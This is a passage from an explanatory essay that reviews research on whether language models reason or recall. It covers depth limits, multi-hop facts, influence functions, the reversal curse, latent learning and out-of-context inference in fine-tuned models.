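Training can fail to teach a model to answer a problem directly even when the model could in principle do so. Liu and Lee trained a small model to answer the cup game directly, using 500 videos that differed only in how the cups moved. After 60 passes through the videos, its accuracy was still no better than chance. They compare this with learning to tell whether a count is odd or even, a problem that lies in TC⁰ but is hard to learn from final answers alone because no small part of the input helps predict the answer.

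The argument shows a need for more steps in sequence, but those steps don't have to be words. A model could run its layers several times before it produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews proofs that such "looped" models can do any deterministic computation that written reasoning can do in the same number of rounds. A model built this way would not need to write out its reasoning to get more sequential steps.

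Finally, the theorems are about inputs of any length, and real inputs have an end. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out how far a fixed number of layers can go. Their method for problems like the cup game resembles the trick of combining swaps in pairs. It needs four layers each time the list doubles in length, plus five more. By their reckoning, a model with 32 layers could handle a list of 107 items and one with 80 layers could handle 440,000. (If the number of doublings has to be a whole number, the limits fall to 64 and about 262,000.)

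They also trained small transformers on a close relative of the five-cup game, using 100 million examples of up to 1,024 items. Doubling the length that a model could handle with at least 95% accuracy took about 4.8 more layers, close to what the theory predicts. Their fitted line puts the limit at about 23 items for 6 layers and a little over 300 for 24. These models were trained only on this task, so a general-purpose model of the same depth may well lose track sooner. Even so, the theorems can't explain why a modern model would lose track of the ball after three swaps.

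### Facts learned in separate places

A model may need written steps even when it has plenty of layers. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, suggest that this is because of how training texts are organised. Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's pages on countries name the capital, and its pages on cities describe the climate, but a country's page rarely describes its capital's climate. They say a model might be able to answer the question directly, but would probably do better if it first wrote that the capital of France is Paris.

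For example, suppose some texts report rainfall and river levels, others report river levels and road closures, and none report both rainfall and road closures. Heavy rain falls on 10% of days. The river is high on 90% of those days and 20% of other days. The road is closed on 80% of days when the river is high and 10% of days when it isn't. Rain affects the road only through the river.

If we ask how likely the road is to be closed after heavy rain, a model that goes by way of the river can calculate

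0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

A model that has to guess directly was never trained on text that mentions rain and roads together, so it might fall back on how often the road is closed overall, which is about 29% of days. It has learned the same facts about rain, rivers and roads as a model that can reason in writing first.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that this gap exists for a chain of variables in which the learner sees only neighbouring pairs. In their proof, the ideal learner has no information about pairs it never saw together, so its direct guess treats every value as equally likely. Its estimates for neighbouring pairs are only partly accurate, but joining them preserves some of that accuracy, so the result is always closer to the truth than the direct guess.

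They then tested the idea with small transformers. They generated ten networks of 100 binary variables, with random links through which some variables influenced others. The training samples listed the values of a few variables that were close together in the network, and 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared in the same sample. After training, they gave the model the value of one variable in such a pair and compared the probability it estimated for the other variable's value with the true probability.

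The model's estimates were significantly better when it first generated values for intermediate variables. The variables it chose itself worked about as well as the ideal ones, while irrelevant variables didn't give the same benefit. Generating these values made little difference when the training samples had each included nearly all the variables. For related variables that had appeared together in training, the direct estimates were already almost perfect.

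A model trained on small neighbourhoods that reasoned step by step also needed less than a third as much training as one trained on whole networks that answered directly, even though the second model's training data showed the relevant pairs together.

With local training, the direct estimates for unseen pairs were not just overall averages, since they differed from those averages nearly as much as the step-by-step estimates did. These figures don't show whether the models joined some of the relationships without writing out the steps or made errors of another kind.

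These experiments explain why a model that has learned every local relationship correctly might still answer badly without written steps. They don't quite settle the objection of someone like Wentworth, who could say that a set of local relationships is what he meant by a bag of map pieces. The defender can reply that people also see the world a little at a time, and that Prystawski and colleagues offer this as a reason why human reasoning is useful too. The experiments show that the pieces can be accurate and that the model can find the right ones to join. Whether that amounts to understanding depends on whether understanding requires the model to have joined them already.

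### Too many conclusions to store

A model can't join every pair of facts during training and store all the conclusions, because they would take up too much space. As a rough estimate, a million facts form about 10¹² ordered pairs. If each pair led to a conclusion that took 20 bits to store, enough to pick one answer out of about a million, the conclusions would take up 2 × 10¹³ bits.

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter (a number in the model's weights). A model with a trillion parameters could then hold 2 × 10¹² bits, a tenth of what the conclusions need. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, but even then the model could store less than a fifth of the conclusions. The million facts themselves, at 20 bits each, would need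 only about ten million parameters at 2 bits per parameter.

This is an upper bound, because very few pairs of facts yield a useful conclusion. Taylor Swift's birth year can be usefully combined with the list of Nobel laureates, but not with the melting point of lead. If each fact combined usefully with ten others, there would be ten million two-step conclusions, and they would fit in a ten-thousandth of the model. But if every extra fact in a chain multiplied the number of conclusions by ten, the conclusions from chains of six facts would fill the whole model.

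So a model can't store every distant consequence of what it knows, but it could easily store many two-step ones, and it doesn't have to if it can work them out in a forward pass. The trillion pairs are also relevant to Patel's question, because nearly all of them are useless and only a few might lead to a discovery.

### Why two-step questions are different

The depth argument is strongest for long computations. If a model can follow a thousand swaps when it writes out the steps but not when it answers directly, we can infer very little from its failure about whether it knows the rule. Training on the task might shorten some of these computations, but it doesn't add layers to the model.

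The question about Swift and the Nobel Prize needs only two steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper includes a method for deciding whether a chain of links joins two points in a network. After some preparatory layers, each pair of layers doubles the length of the chain the model can follow. A 32-layer model using this method can search a network of 128 points, although it needs a very large number of blank tokens as working space. A chain of two links, like the one in the Swift question, needs only one doubling.

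That method reads the links from the context, whereas a model answering the Swift question has to find both facts in its weights. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a trained model will succeed, and only measuring performance on two-hop questions can show how often it does. But a model with dozens of layers has enough for two steps, so too few layers can't be the reason when it fails.

The same goes for the question of whether the enzyme would clean up plastic in the sea. A model might know the enzyme's temperature limit and how cold the sea is, yet still recommend the enzyme whenever it answers directly. Its defenders can explain this by pointing out that its training texts never mentioned the two facts together. That may well be correct, but it is also what the sceptic means by saying that the model learned them separately.

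## The view that recall and reasoning cannot be cleanly separated

A third view is that recalling a fact and reasoning with it cannot be cleanly separated, because training gives a model its ways of reasoning as well as its facts, and most questions call for both. People who argue about whether a model should need written reasoning usually treat the two as different abilities.

Someone who works out 17 × 8 may remember that she can split 17 into 10 and 7, that 10 × 8 is 80 and that 7 × 8 is 56. She then adds 80 and 56 to get 136. Even the addition relies on sums she learned as a child, but if she has never seen 17 × 8 before, she didn't recall the answer. It would be odd to insist that she only recalled or only reasoned.

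A model's weights can hold methods as well as facts. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a very small transformer to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours on a clock do at 12. At first it memorised its training sums and got others wrong. After much more training it got the others right too, and the researchers found that it was computing sums as rotations around a circle. It did this in a single forward pass, which we could describe equally well as recalling a procedure or as reasoning silently.

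Recall can also depend on what is in the context. According to *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at producing a fact when its context already listed related facts.

Most people accept that a language model's recall and reasoning both come from training. It is less clear whether we can tell how much each contributed to a particular answer.

### Tracing answers back to training documents

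If a model recalls an answer, documents that state the answer should have contributed most to it, whereas documents that show how to solve such problems may matter more if it reasons. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for both kinds of document in the training data of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

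The most direct way to measure a document's contribution would be to remove it from the training set, train the model again, and see how much less likely the answer became. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. An *influence function* estimates the result from a single trained model. Roughly, the influence of a document d on an answer a is

∇log p(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(d).

Here ∇log p(d) is the direction of weight change that raises the document's probability fastest, and ∇log p(a) is the same for the answer. The matrix H describes how sharply the training error curves upwards in each direction, and multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to changes that barely raise the error on the rest of the training data. The score is positive if learning the document also makes the answer more likely. For example, in a toy model with two weights and H left out, if the document's direction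 is (2, 1) and the answer's is (3, −1), the score is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so learning the document makes the answer more likely.

Ruis and colleagues gave each model 40 factual questions, such as how tall the world's tallest mountain is, and 40 mathematics problems. For each problem, the models had to do a two-step calculation like (7 − 4) × 7, find the slope of a line through two points, or solve a simple equation for x, and they wrote out their steps. The researchers then ranked 5 million documents from the training data by their influence on each answer.

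For 55% of the factual questions, the smaller model's 500 most influential documents included one that gave the answer. The figure for the larger model was 30%, probably because its questions were more obscure. For the mathematics problems, the researchers found the answer twice for the smaller model and never for the larger, even though they counted cases where different documents supplied different steps. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, the sample did include documents that contained the result of a step, but they weren't among the 500 most influential.

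Many of the influential documents showed a method instead. For example, the slope of the line through (1, 3) and (4, 9) is (9 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 2. Documents that gave the slope formula, in code or in mathematical notation, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence the others, whereas most factual questions had their own set of influential documents.

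This suggests that the models' written reasoning depended on procedures they had learned from texts. It also shows a clear difference between recall and reasoning, which is some evidence against the view that the two can't be separated. But the questions came from opposite extremes, with recall at one end and reasoning at the other. A question that needs both would better test whether the two patterns blend. For example, working out how much taller Everest is than K2 takes two remembered heights and a subtraction.

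The study also covered only a sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the highly ranked documents were clearly relevant and questions that looked like the mathematics problems but required no reasoning mostly didn't share influential documents. But the study leaves out fine-tuning and treats the model's attention as fixed.

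Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, question whether influence functions can be misled, since a document may score highly because of a feature that merely tends to accompany the relevant one. To test this, they trained pairs of small models, one on a full set of texts and the other on the same texts without the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical pattern. If only the first model learned the fact or pattern, influence functions should pick out the removed sentences. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern. So the high rank of a slope formula is good evidence that it was relevant, but weaker evidence that the model learned the method from it.

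A more direct test is to teach a model a procedure and see whether it can carry it out. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that Ruis co-wrote, did this by fine-tuning models on the code of made-up functions without showing what the functions produced. The models learned to run these functions only if they also trained on other functions for which they saw both the code and worked examples. They could then run them even when answering directly, though less reliably than when the code was in the context. Training on a single piece of code could be as effective as training on up to 100 worked examples.

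*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) adds that models fine-tuned on invented algorithms in Python could use them in other programming languages, so they had learned more than the Python text. In these experiments, training on text that only described a procedure gave models some ability to carry it out. That ability is hard to classify as either stored knowledge or reasoning.

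### How one training process produces both

A model can learn in training to find an answer in its context or to store it in its weights, and the training data affects which it learns. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on sequences of labelled handwritten characters, each sequence ending in a character for the model to label. They tested in-context learning with new characters whose labels appeared only in the sequence, and tested what the weights held with characters from training whose labels did not appear in the sequence.

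Models learned to use the context when the data was "bursty", meaning that a character tended to appear several times in one sequence and then not for a long while, as names do in news stories. When characters were spread evenly, models stored the labels in their weights instead. Usually one ability came at the expense of the other, but a single model could acquire both when a few characters were very common and many were rare, as words are in ordinary language.

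The balance can also change during training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh and colleagues (2023) used data for which either strategy would work. In-context learning appeared first, then faded as the models came to rely on their weights. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that the strategy left at the end was a hybrid, in which the model used the label stored in its weights only if that label also appeared somewhere in the context. The hybrid shared some internal machinery with in-context learning, so the two strategies helped each other develop as well as competing.

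The hybrid is good evidence that recall and use of the context can merge. The rest of the evidence is more mixed, because two strategies must be distinct to compete, and the researchers could test them separately. Copying a label from a matching example is also much simpler than writing out a chain of reasoning.

*Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar competition in language models. The models were given sample problems with sound reasoning but wrong final answers. With four or five samples, the errors made little difference, and the models mostly relied on what they had learned in training. With 40 samples, their accuracy on school mathematics and on questions about dates fell by nearly half. In a task about coin flips, where the samples swapped "yes" and "no", even a model with 8 billion parameters began to reverse its answers.

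### Changing the rules of a familiar task

If a model's reasoning depends on procedures it has practised, it should do worse when someone changes the rules, even if the new problem is no harder. Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, using tasks such as addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. In that system 35 + 47 is 83 instead of 82, because 5 + 7 makes one nine and three ones. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers very well in base 10 but much worse in base 9, even when it wrote out its steps. It still did better than chance in base 9, so it had not just memorised sums.

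Models newer than GPT-4 have shown a related weakness. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six models multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics and replaced the correct option with "none of the above". A model that had worked out the answer should choose the new option, but accuracy typically fell by about 35 percentage points. When the researchers kept the correct option and added "none of the above" as an extra wrong one, accuracy typically fell by only about one point.

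This suggests the models often picked the most familiar or plausible option instead of deriving an answer. They may also have been reluctant to choose "none of the above", which would lower their scores regardless of how they reasoned. Writing out steps made some models more robust on the mathematics questions, but didn't remove the problem. The largest of the six had 27 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

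Training can reduce a model's dependence on familiar cases. Cook and colleagues taught models ciphers that shift each letter by some number of places. A shift of 13 is much more common on the web than other shifts, and they made it similarly common in their worked examples. Training on the code for the ciphers reduced the bias that such examples produce, presumably because the code treats every shift the same way.

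### The Monty Hall dispute

When later models solve an altered puzzle that earlier ones failed, they may have become better at reasoning, or people may have written more about the puzzle. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue for the second explanation in many such cases, though they accept that better design and training can also improve models.

Their example is the Monty Hall puzzle. A game-show host shows a contestant three boxes. One contains a car, and the other two each contain a goat. She chooses box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers to let her switch to box B. She should switch, because box A still has only a one-in-three chance of containing the car.

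In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still recommended switching, although the contestant could see where the car was. It later got this version right. Collins and Thorne presume that it had learned from online discussions of Fraser's puzzle, or that its developers had put in the answer by hand.

They then invented a version in which the survivors of an apocalypse play the game. In April 2025 they gave it to 20 models, and all of them recommended switching to win the car. They also asked ten people to answer and explain their reasoning, and all ten considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car. Someone who wants a goat should stay with box A, which has a two-in-three chance of containing one, or take the goat from box C if the rules allow it.

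The models missed something that people noticed, but the comparison has weaknesses. The question doesn't say what the contestant wants, and the usual aim of the game is to win the car. The researchers also left out four of the 14 human replies. One was simply "yes", the same advice the models gave. Two of the ten people whose replies they kept had trouble with the original puzzle, whereas the models applied its logic correctly.

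Another of their tests counts against their explanation. Collins kept the doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled this perfectly. He and Thorne admit that how it did this "remains a puzzle". If nobody had written about that version, the model must have adapted something it had learned, perhaps from discussions of glass doors, so its success would depend on both the written record and reasoning.

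They predict that models will solve the apocalypse version within a year or two, after people have discussed it. But models that had become better at reasoning should solve it too, so their success wouldn't show whether their reasoning had improved or only the written record had changed. A better test would be to invent new versions for each generation of models. If only the written record had changed, new models would fail on these versions as often as old ones did. Researchers could also train two models that differ only in whether their data includes discussions of glass doors, and test both on the version with the goats' droppings.

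### Recall and reasoning as ends of a continuum

Wang and colleagues treat recall and reasoning as two ends of a continuum. They define knowledge retrieval as recalling information with little or no change, and reasoning as deriving information through intermediate steps such as calculation or comparison. They classified 24 sets of questions by whether each mainly required retrieval or reasoning, and tested 16 models with between 2 billion and just over 30 billion parameters.

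Even this classification is debatable. The paper counts QASC, a set of school science questions, as mainly a test of knowledge, although QASC's designers meant it to require combining facts. The paper puts GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, in the reasoning group but acknowledges that GPQA requires a lot of knowledge.

They also looked for differences inside the models. One measure, the share of internal values close to zero, seemed to arrange the 24 sets in a smooth order. But much of that order disappeared when they added the word "Answer:" to the end of every question, which showed that the measure depended heavily on how each question ended. Even before the change, it did not reliably separate the knowledge tests from the reasoning tests.

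They had more success with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier used to predict the correct option from a model's internal state before the model answers. They used it on two knowledge tests and two reasoning tests. In two of the three models, the probe did clearly better on the knowledge tests than always guessing the most common option, but barely better on the reasoning tests. For the third model, Qwen2.5-7B, the gains over guessing were as follows.

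| Test | Main demand | Gain over guessing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Knowledge | 69 |
| BioMixQA | Knowledge | 22 |
| LogiQA | Reasoning | 18 |
| MathQA | Reasoning | 11 |

The largest gap by far is between the two knowledge tests. This model's results look more like a continuum than two separate groups, though four tests are too few to establish that.

A probe can also fail when the answer is present, because the answer may be in a form that a simple classifier can't read. Unlike Anthropic's researchers, who replaced a model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, these researchers didn't change anything inside the models, so their measurements can't show which internal patterns help to produce an answer.

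### When a difference of degree matters

Even if there is no sharp line between recall and reasoning, the difference can still matter. A model that reliably follows the ball in the cup game can't be recalling the answers, whereas it has to have learned the year a library opened. The difference also matters in practice. When Wang and colleagues prompted models to reason step by step, reasoning scores rose for 14 of the 16 models, but they found no reliable change in knowledge scores.

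Someone who thinks recall and reasoning can't be cleanly separated can accept all this and still expect results that the other views don't predict. Suppose a model adds numbers in base 10 and base 9, with the same number of digits and carries. If its only limitation is a lack of room for intermediate steps, writing them out should make it equally accurate in both bases. If its reasoning depends on how much training it has had on a procedure, it should remain less accurate in base 9 even when it writes out the steps, and the gap should narrow gradually as it trains on more base 9. Wu and colleagues' results with GPT-4 fit the second prediction better.

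The enzyme that stops working below 60 degrees provides another test. A model that recommends it for cleaning the sea may only lack practice at combining such facts, though someone who expects understanding to show in direct answers would say the model hasn't understood the temperature limit. If lack of practice is the cause, training the model on texts that work out where other enzymes would fail should improve its direct answers about this one, even if those texts never mention it.

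## Does training draw out the consequences of what it stores?

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also say who the first woman in space was. In 2023, researchers found that language models often could not make this inference with facts they had learned in training. It is about the easiest inference to draw from a fact, so it is a good first test of whether training teaches a model a fact's consequences as well as the fact itself.

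### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on short sentences about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, which all put the name first for some facts and the description first for others. The researchers then asked about the facts in both orders and got these results from the largest GPT-3 model.

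| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps that order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

(The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.)

After training on sentences that put the name first, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random one when it read the description, so it had not even partly learned the reversed facts. The failure persisted when the researchers added other facts in both orders, used a much larger set of documents, or tested models of different sizes and from another family.

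Yet the same models could reverse statements in context. When the prompt contained the sentence about Barrington, along with three examples of the task, even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters was right at least 96% of the time. So the models could work out that if A is B then B is A, but they didn't apply this to what they had stored.

GPT-4 showed a similar imbalance with real people. It could name the parents of celebrities 79% of the time. When Berglund and colleagues asked it for the children of those parents, it named the celebrity at least once in ten tries for only 33% of them. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers didn't know what GPT-4's training texts contained, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals. However,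 Llama models without that kind of training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

People also find some things, such as the alphabet, harder to recall backwards. But the researchers knew of no human case in which learning a fact in one order gave no help at all with recalling it in the other.

The reversal curse is evidence against explaining failures of direct answers by a shortage of computation. Reversing a statement takes one step, and the models did this in a single forward pass when the statement was in the prompt. Their failure must come from how training stores facts.

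### Why one order need not teach the other

A language model learns by predicting each token from the tokens before it. If a sentence consists of a name A followed by a description B, training on it raises

log p(A) + log p(B | A),

where p(B | A) is the probability the model gives to B after reading A. A question that starts from the description depends on p(A | B), which doesn't appear in this sum.

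When a model comes to expect "A is B" more strongly, the laws of probability don't require it to do the same for "B is A", because the two are different pieces of text. But writers often state a fact in both orders, and a model that had learned this pattern should expect "B is A" more strongly after reading "A is B". Berglund and colleagues conclude that the models they tested are not good learners in this sense.

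They also sketch an explanation in terms of the weights. Training on the sentence about Barrington may change the model's representation of her to include her film. It would make sense to change the film's representation to include her too, but each change to the weights is "myopic", as they put it, and depends only on predicting the text at hand. They point to work by Grosse and colleagues, who used influence functions and found that documents in which A comes before B do far more to help a model produce B when given A than documents with the opposite order.

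If this explanation is right, a different training objective should help, and it does. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal test on which Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact in the reversed version, and these models did far better at reversal. According to the same paper, training on more text won't remove the problem, even with trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare.

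A model that passes these tests may still not have drawn the consequence. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared several such objectives and found that models could answer reversed questions only if training had made them predict what the question asks for. They found little sign inside the models of a single representation of each fact that worked in both directions, and the two directions seemed more like facts stored separately. On this evidence, the improved training teaches the model the reversed statement as a second fact rather than as a consequence of the first.

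*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models can recognise reversed answers they can't produce, and that reasoning before answering can help. It concludes that the models have learned the association but can't recall it equally well in both directions. This is hard to reconcile with Berglund's results on invented facts, where the correct name was no more likely than a random one. One possible reason for the difference is that texts about real people occasionally state a fact in both orders.

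### The same texts in the context and in the weights

Reversal is only one kind of inference, and a fair comparison between the context and the weights should use the same information in both. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made this comparison with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on a set of documents or put the documents in its context. (For the largest sets, they put in only an eighth of the documents, since many repeated the same facts and very long contexts confused the model.)

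The experiment used nonsense words in place of most content words so that the model could not rely on facts it already knew. It compared the probabilities the model gave to several possible answers, so the model wrote no reasoning steps in either condition.

| Inference | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a fact about a celebrity | From a film to its director | Near zero after fine-tuning, near perfect in context |
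| Reversing a comparison | Femp are more dangerous than glon, so glon are less dangerous than femp | Better in context, by a smaller margin |
| Syllogism | All glon are yomp and all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp | Above chance after fine-tuning, much better in context |
| Placing a new category | The texts say only what larger group the category belongs to | Hard in both conditions |

The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing on the celebrities because it preferred names it had learned to produce in training, whatever the question was.

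With the premises in its context, the model could therefore combine them in its forward pass without writing anything. People who defend written reasoning usually say that it gives a model more steps. These results suggest that it might also help by putting stored facts into the context, where the model can use them more flexibly.

Fine-tuning did better when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues built 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, copying real relationships but using invented words, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". The fine-tuned model reversed these facts with above-chance accuracy. The researchers suggest that related facts gave it another way to reach the answer. A model that has read "birds include eagles" may not be able to reverse it, but if it has also read that eagles have wings, it may guess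 that an eagle is a type of bird. They describe this as association, if not logic.

Learning in context did not always work better than fine-tuning. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of the model did worse in context than after fine-tuning. The larger model also became much worse at reversing facts in context when the researchers changed the celebrities' names to nonsense. When they taught it a made-up procedure resembling differentiation in calculus, learning in context worked better with a few examples, but fine-tuning improved as the number of examples grew.

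The researchers then used the model's ability to reason in context to improve its training. They asked a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, and to write out what followed from each document given all the others. Adding these inferences to the fine-tuning texts brought the score on reversed celebrity facts close to the score in context. On several other tests, the fine-tuned model now did better than the model with the documents in context.

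Everything the model wrote was already implied by the original documents, so its text added no new information about the world to the training set. The model could infer these consequences, but ordinary fine-tuning had not drawn them out. These results come from one family of models, though, and the researchers did not test any newer models trained to reason at length.

### Latent learning

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by members of the same group, argues that the reversal curse belongs to a broader pattern. Its title comes from experiments on rats that Hugh Blodgett reported in 1929 and Edward Tolman later developed. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty wandered through a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When the experimenters put them back in the maze hungry, they hurried to the food. They had learned where it was before they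 had any use for it. Animals with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in remembering particular events, lose this ability in some experiments but not in others.

The paper describes the pattern with three symbols. Let x be what the model reads, t a task, and f(x, t) the correct answer. Suppose a model trains on the sequence

[x, t, f(x, t)],

where x is "Plato taught Aristotle", t is "Who did Plato teach?" and the answer is "Aristotle". Now let t′ be a different task, "Who taught Aristotle?", and let x′ be an empty context. The authors predict that the model will behave as follows.

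| Sequence | What the model reads | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| [x, t] | "Plato taught Aristotle. Who did Plato teach?" | Correct |
| [x′, t] | "Who did Plato teach?" | Correct |
| [x, t′] | "Plato taught Aristotle. Who taught Aristotle?" | Correct |
| [x′, t′] | "Who taught Aristotle?" | Wrong |

Success in the second row shows that the model has stored the fact, and success in the third shows that it can reverse the fact when it sees it. It has everything it needs for the fourth row and still fails. (Real models know who taught Aristotle, because plenty of texts say so in both orders. The example only illustrates the pattern.)

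The authors tested this by training small transformers from scratch, so they knew everything the models had read. One set of texts consisted of 4,096 codebooks, each a table for replacing one set of symbols with another. Suppose a codebook replaces A with Q, B with M and C with Z. The training texts include the whole table and many messages encoded with it, but none of those messages contains a C. After training, a model could recite the table, including the entry for C. It could also encode C when the table was in its context, but it almost always failed without it.

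Another set contained 20,000 facts about relations between 1,000 invented things. The models saw 19,800 of these facts in both directions and the other 200 in only one. They could reverse facts given in context, but they scored close to zero on the reversals of those 200. This is evidence against the idea that models fail at reversal only because they have had too little practice. Practice helped these models reverse facts in the context, but the benefit did not carry over to facts stored in the weights.

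Another experiment recreated the rats' maze. An artificial agent learned to find 15 objects in each maze and often passed five others that it never had to look for. When those five later became its targets, it was much worse at finding them, although it sometimes came across one by exploring.

Associations helped again in a larger version of the texts about animals and objects. Models did fairly well on reversals when similar things had similar properties, but worse without those clues.

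### What perfect retrieval restores

If models can use facts flexibly in context, bringing past experience back into the context should help. The experiments tested this by adding earlier documents to what the model read, including at least one relevant to the task. With this help, models did very well at reversing the 200 facts and encoding the unused symbols. The benefit was small on the texts about animals and objects. It was clear in the mazes, but the agents still performed far below their usual level.

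The experimenters found the relevant documents for the models. In one version of the maze, they even chose earlier routes that started near the agent's position and contained the target object. The results show what a model could do with a perfect memory for past texts, but not that it could find the right text for itself, a problem Lampinen and colleagues say they deliberately set aside.

Even perfect retrieval helped a model little if it hadn't learned to use it. When the training texts never put both directions of a fact in one document, the models with retrieval got only about 12% of the reversals right, and about 6% in the equivalent test with codebooks. Irrelevant documents didn't help at all.

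Written reasoning can draw out some consequences of what a model has stored, since the model can write down a fact and then read it back. But to answer "Who taught Aristotle?" from the stored fact "Plato taught Aristotle", it would have to write a sentence that begins with the name it is looking for. It could instead go through the Greek philosophers one by one and recall whom each of them taught, which works if the list of candidates is short and obvious. To find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son this way, the model would have to think of trying Tom Cruise among thousands of other people.

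### When training does draw a conclusion

Some experiments have found models doing things we would not expect from these results. *Taken out of context* tested models on seven fictional chatbots, each with its own task, such as the German-speaking Pangolin. The training texts described the tested chatbots but included no examples of them doing their tasks. With no paraphrases, accuracy was about 0%. Once a tenth of the descriptions were paraphrases, it rose clearly above the 2% that an untrained model scored. Larger models did better.

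The models also had some success when the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so that they had to combine "Latent AI makes Pangolin" with "Pangolin answers in German". (How well models join stored facts in this way when they answer is a large subject of its own.)

Lampinen and colleagues reply that these scores are usually low, and that associations between the company, the chatbot and the language may be enough to produce the right behaviour. Word order is another reason the result doesn't contradict the reversal curse. In the example sentences, Latent AI comes before Pangolin and Pangolin before German, so the model never has to recall an association in reverse.

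The same project found that models came to favour the more reliable of two sources, although it tested this only by asking them to recall descriptions. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests how this might happen. If later training examples agree with one source and contradict the other, a model could infer which source to trust even if no text states it.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, removed the statements altogether, leaving only scattered evidence for each hidden fact. They call recovering such a fact *inductive out-of-context reasoning*.

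In one experiment, researchers gave five cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 questions and answers per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from another place. One gives the distance between City 50337 and Sydney as 16,900 kilometres, which places the city somewhere on a huge circle around Sydney. A second distance, from Santiago, gives another circle, and the two cross at no more than two points. A third distance would usually settle which point is right. But the researchers added errors of up to 200 kilometres and left out all places within 2,000 kilometres of the hidden city, so a model needed many distances to identify it reliably.

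When asked which city the code name stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time without writing any reasoning. It could also use the answer to choose a food commonly eaten there. With four foods from nearby countries as alternatives, it gave the correct food an average probability of 57%, where guessing would give 20%. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on questions about the hidden cities.

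The models also recovered mathematical functions from training examples that each showed one input and its output. After seeing that a function with a meaningless name turned 19 into 6, along with thousands of similar examples for this and other functions, the model could write the function's definition, divide by three and round down. It could do this for most of the 19 functions but struggled with those that combined multiplication and addition, such as 3x + 2. It could often work out the input from the output, although it had only seen them in the other order. Treutlein and colleagues think it avoided the reversal curse here because it already knew how to invert familiar functions.

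In a third experiment, the models were trained on single flips of biased coins. A learner needs at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. The models often gave the wrong answer when asked directly, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave more probability to the answer "0.8". In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell from these probabilities which coin a GPT-3.5 model had been trained on.

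Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even if the researchers gave it distances to nearby Turkish cities, because it favoured the better-known city too strongly. The models were also weak at combining two functions they had learned separately. When they had to apply one function to the result of another, they beat the comparison score by only 6%.

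They also put up to 200 of the training examples in the context and asked for direct answers. GPT-3.5 did worse this way than after fine-tuning, and it essentially failed on the cities and the coins. They infer that the fine-tuned models had probably identified the city during training, since a model that can't work it out from 200 examples in its context is unlikely to do so from remembered examples in a single forward pass.

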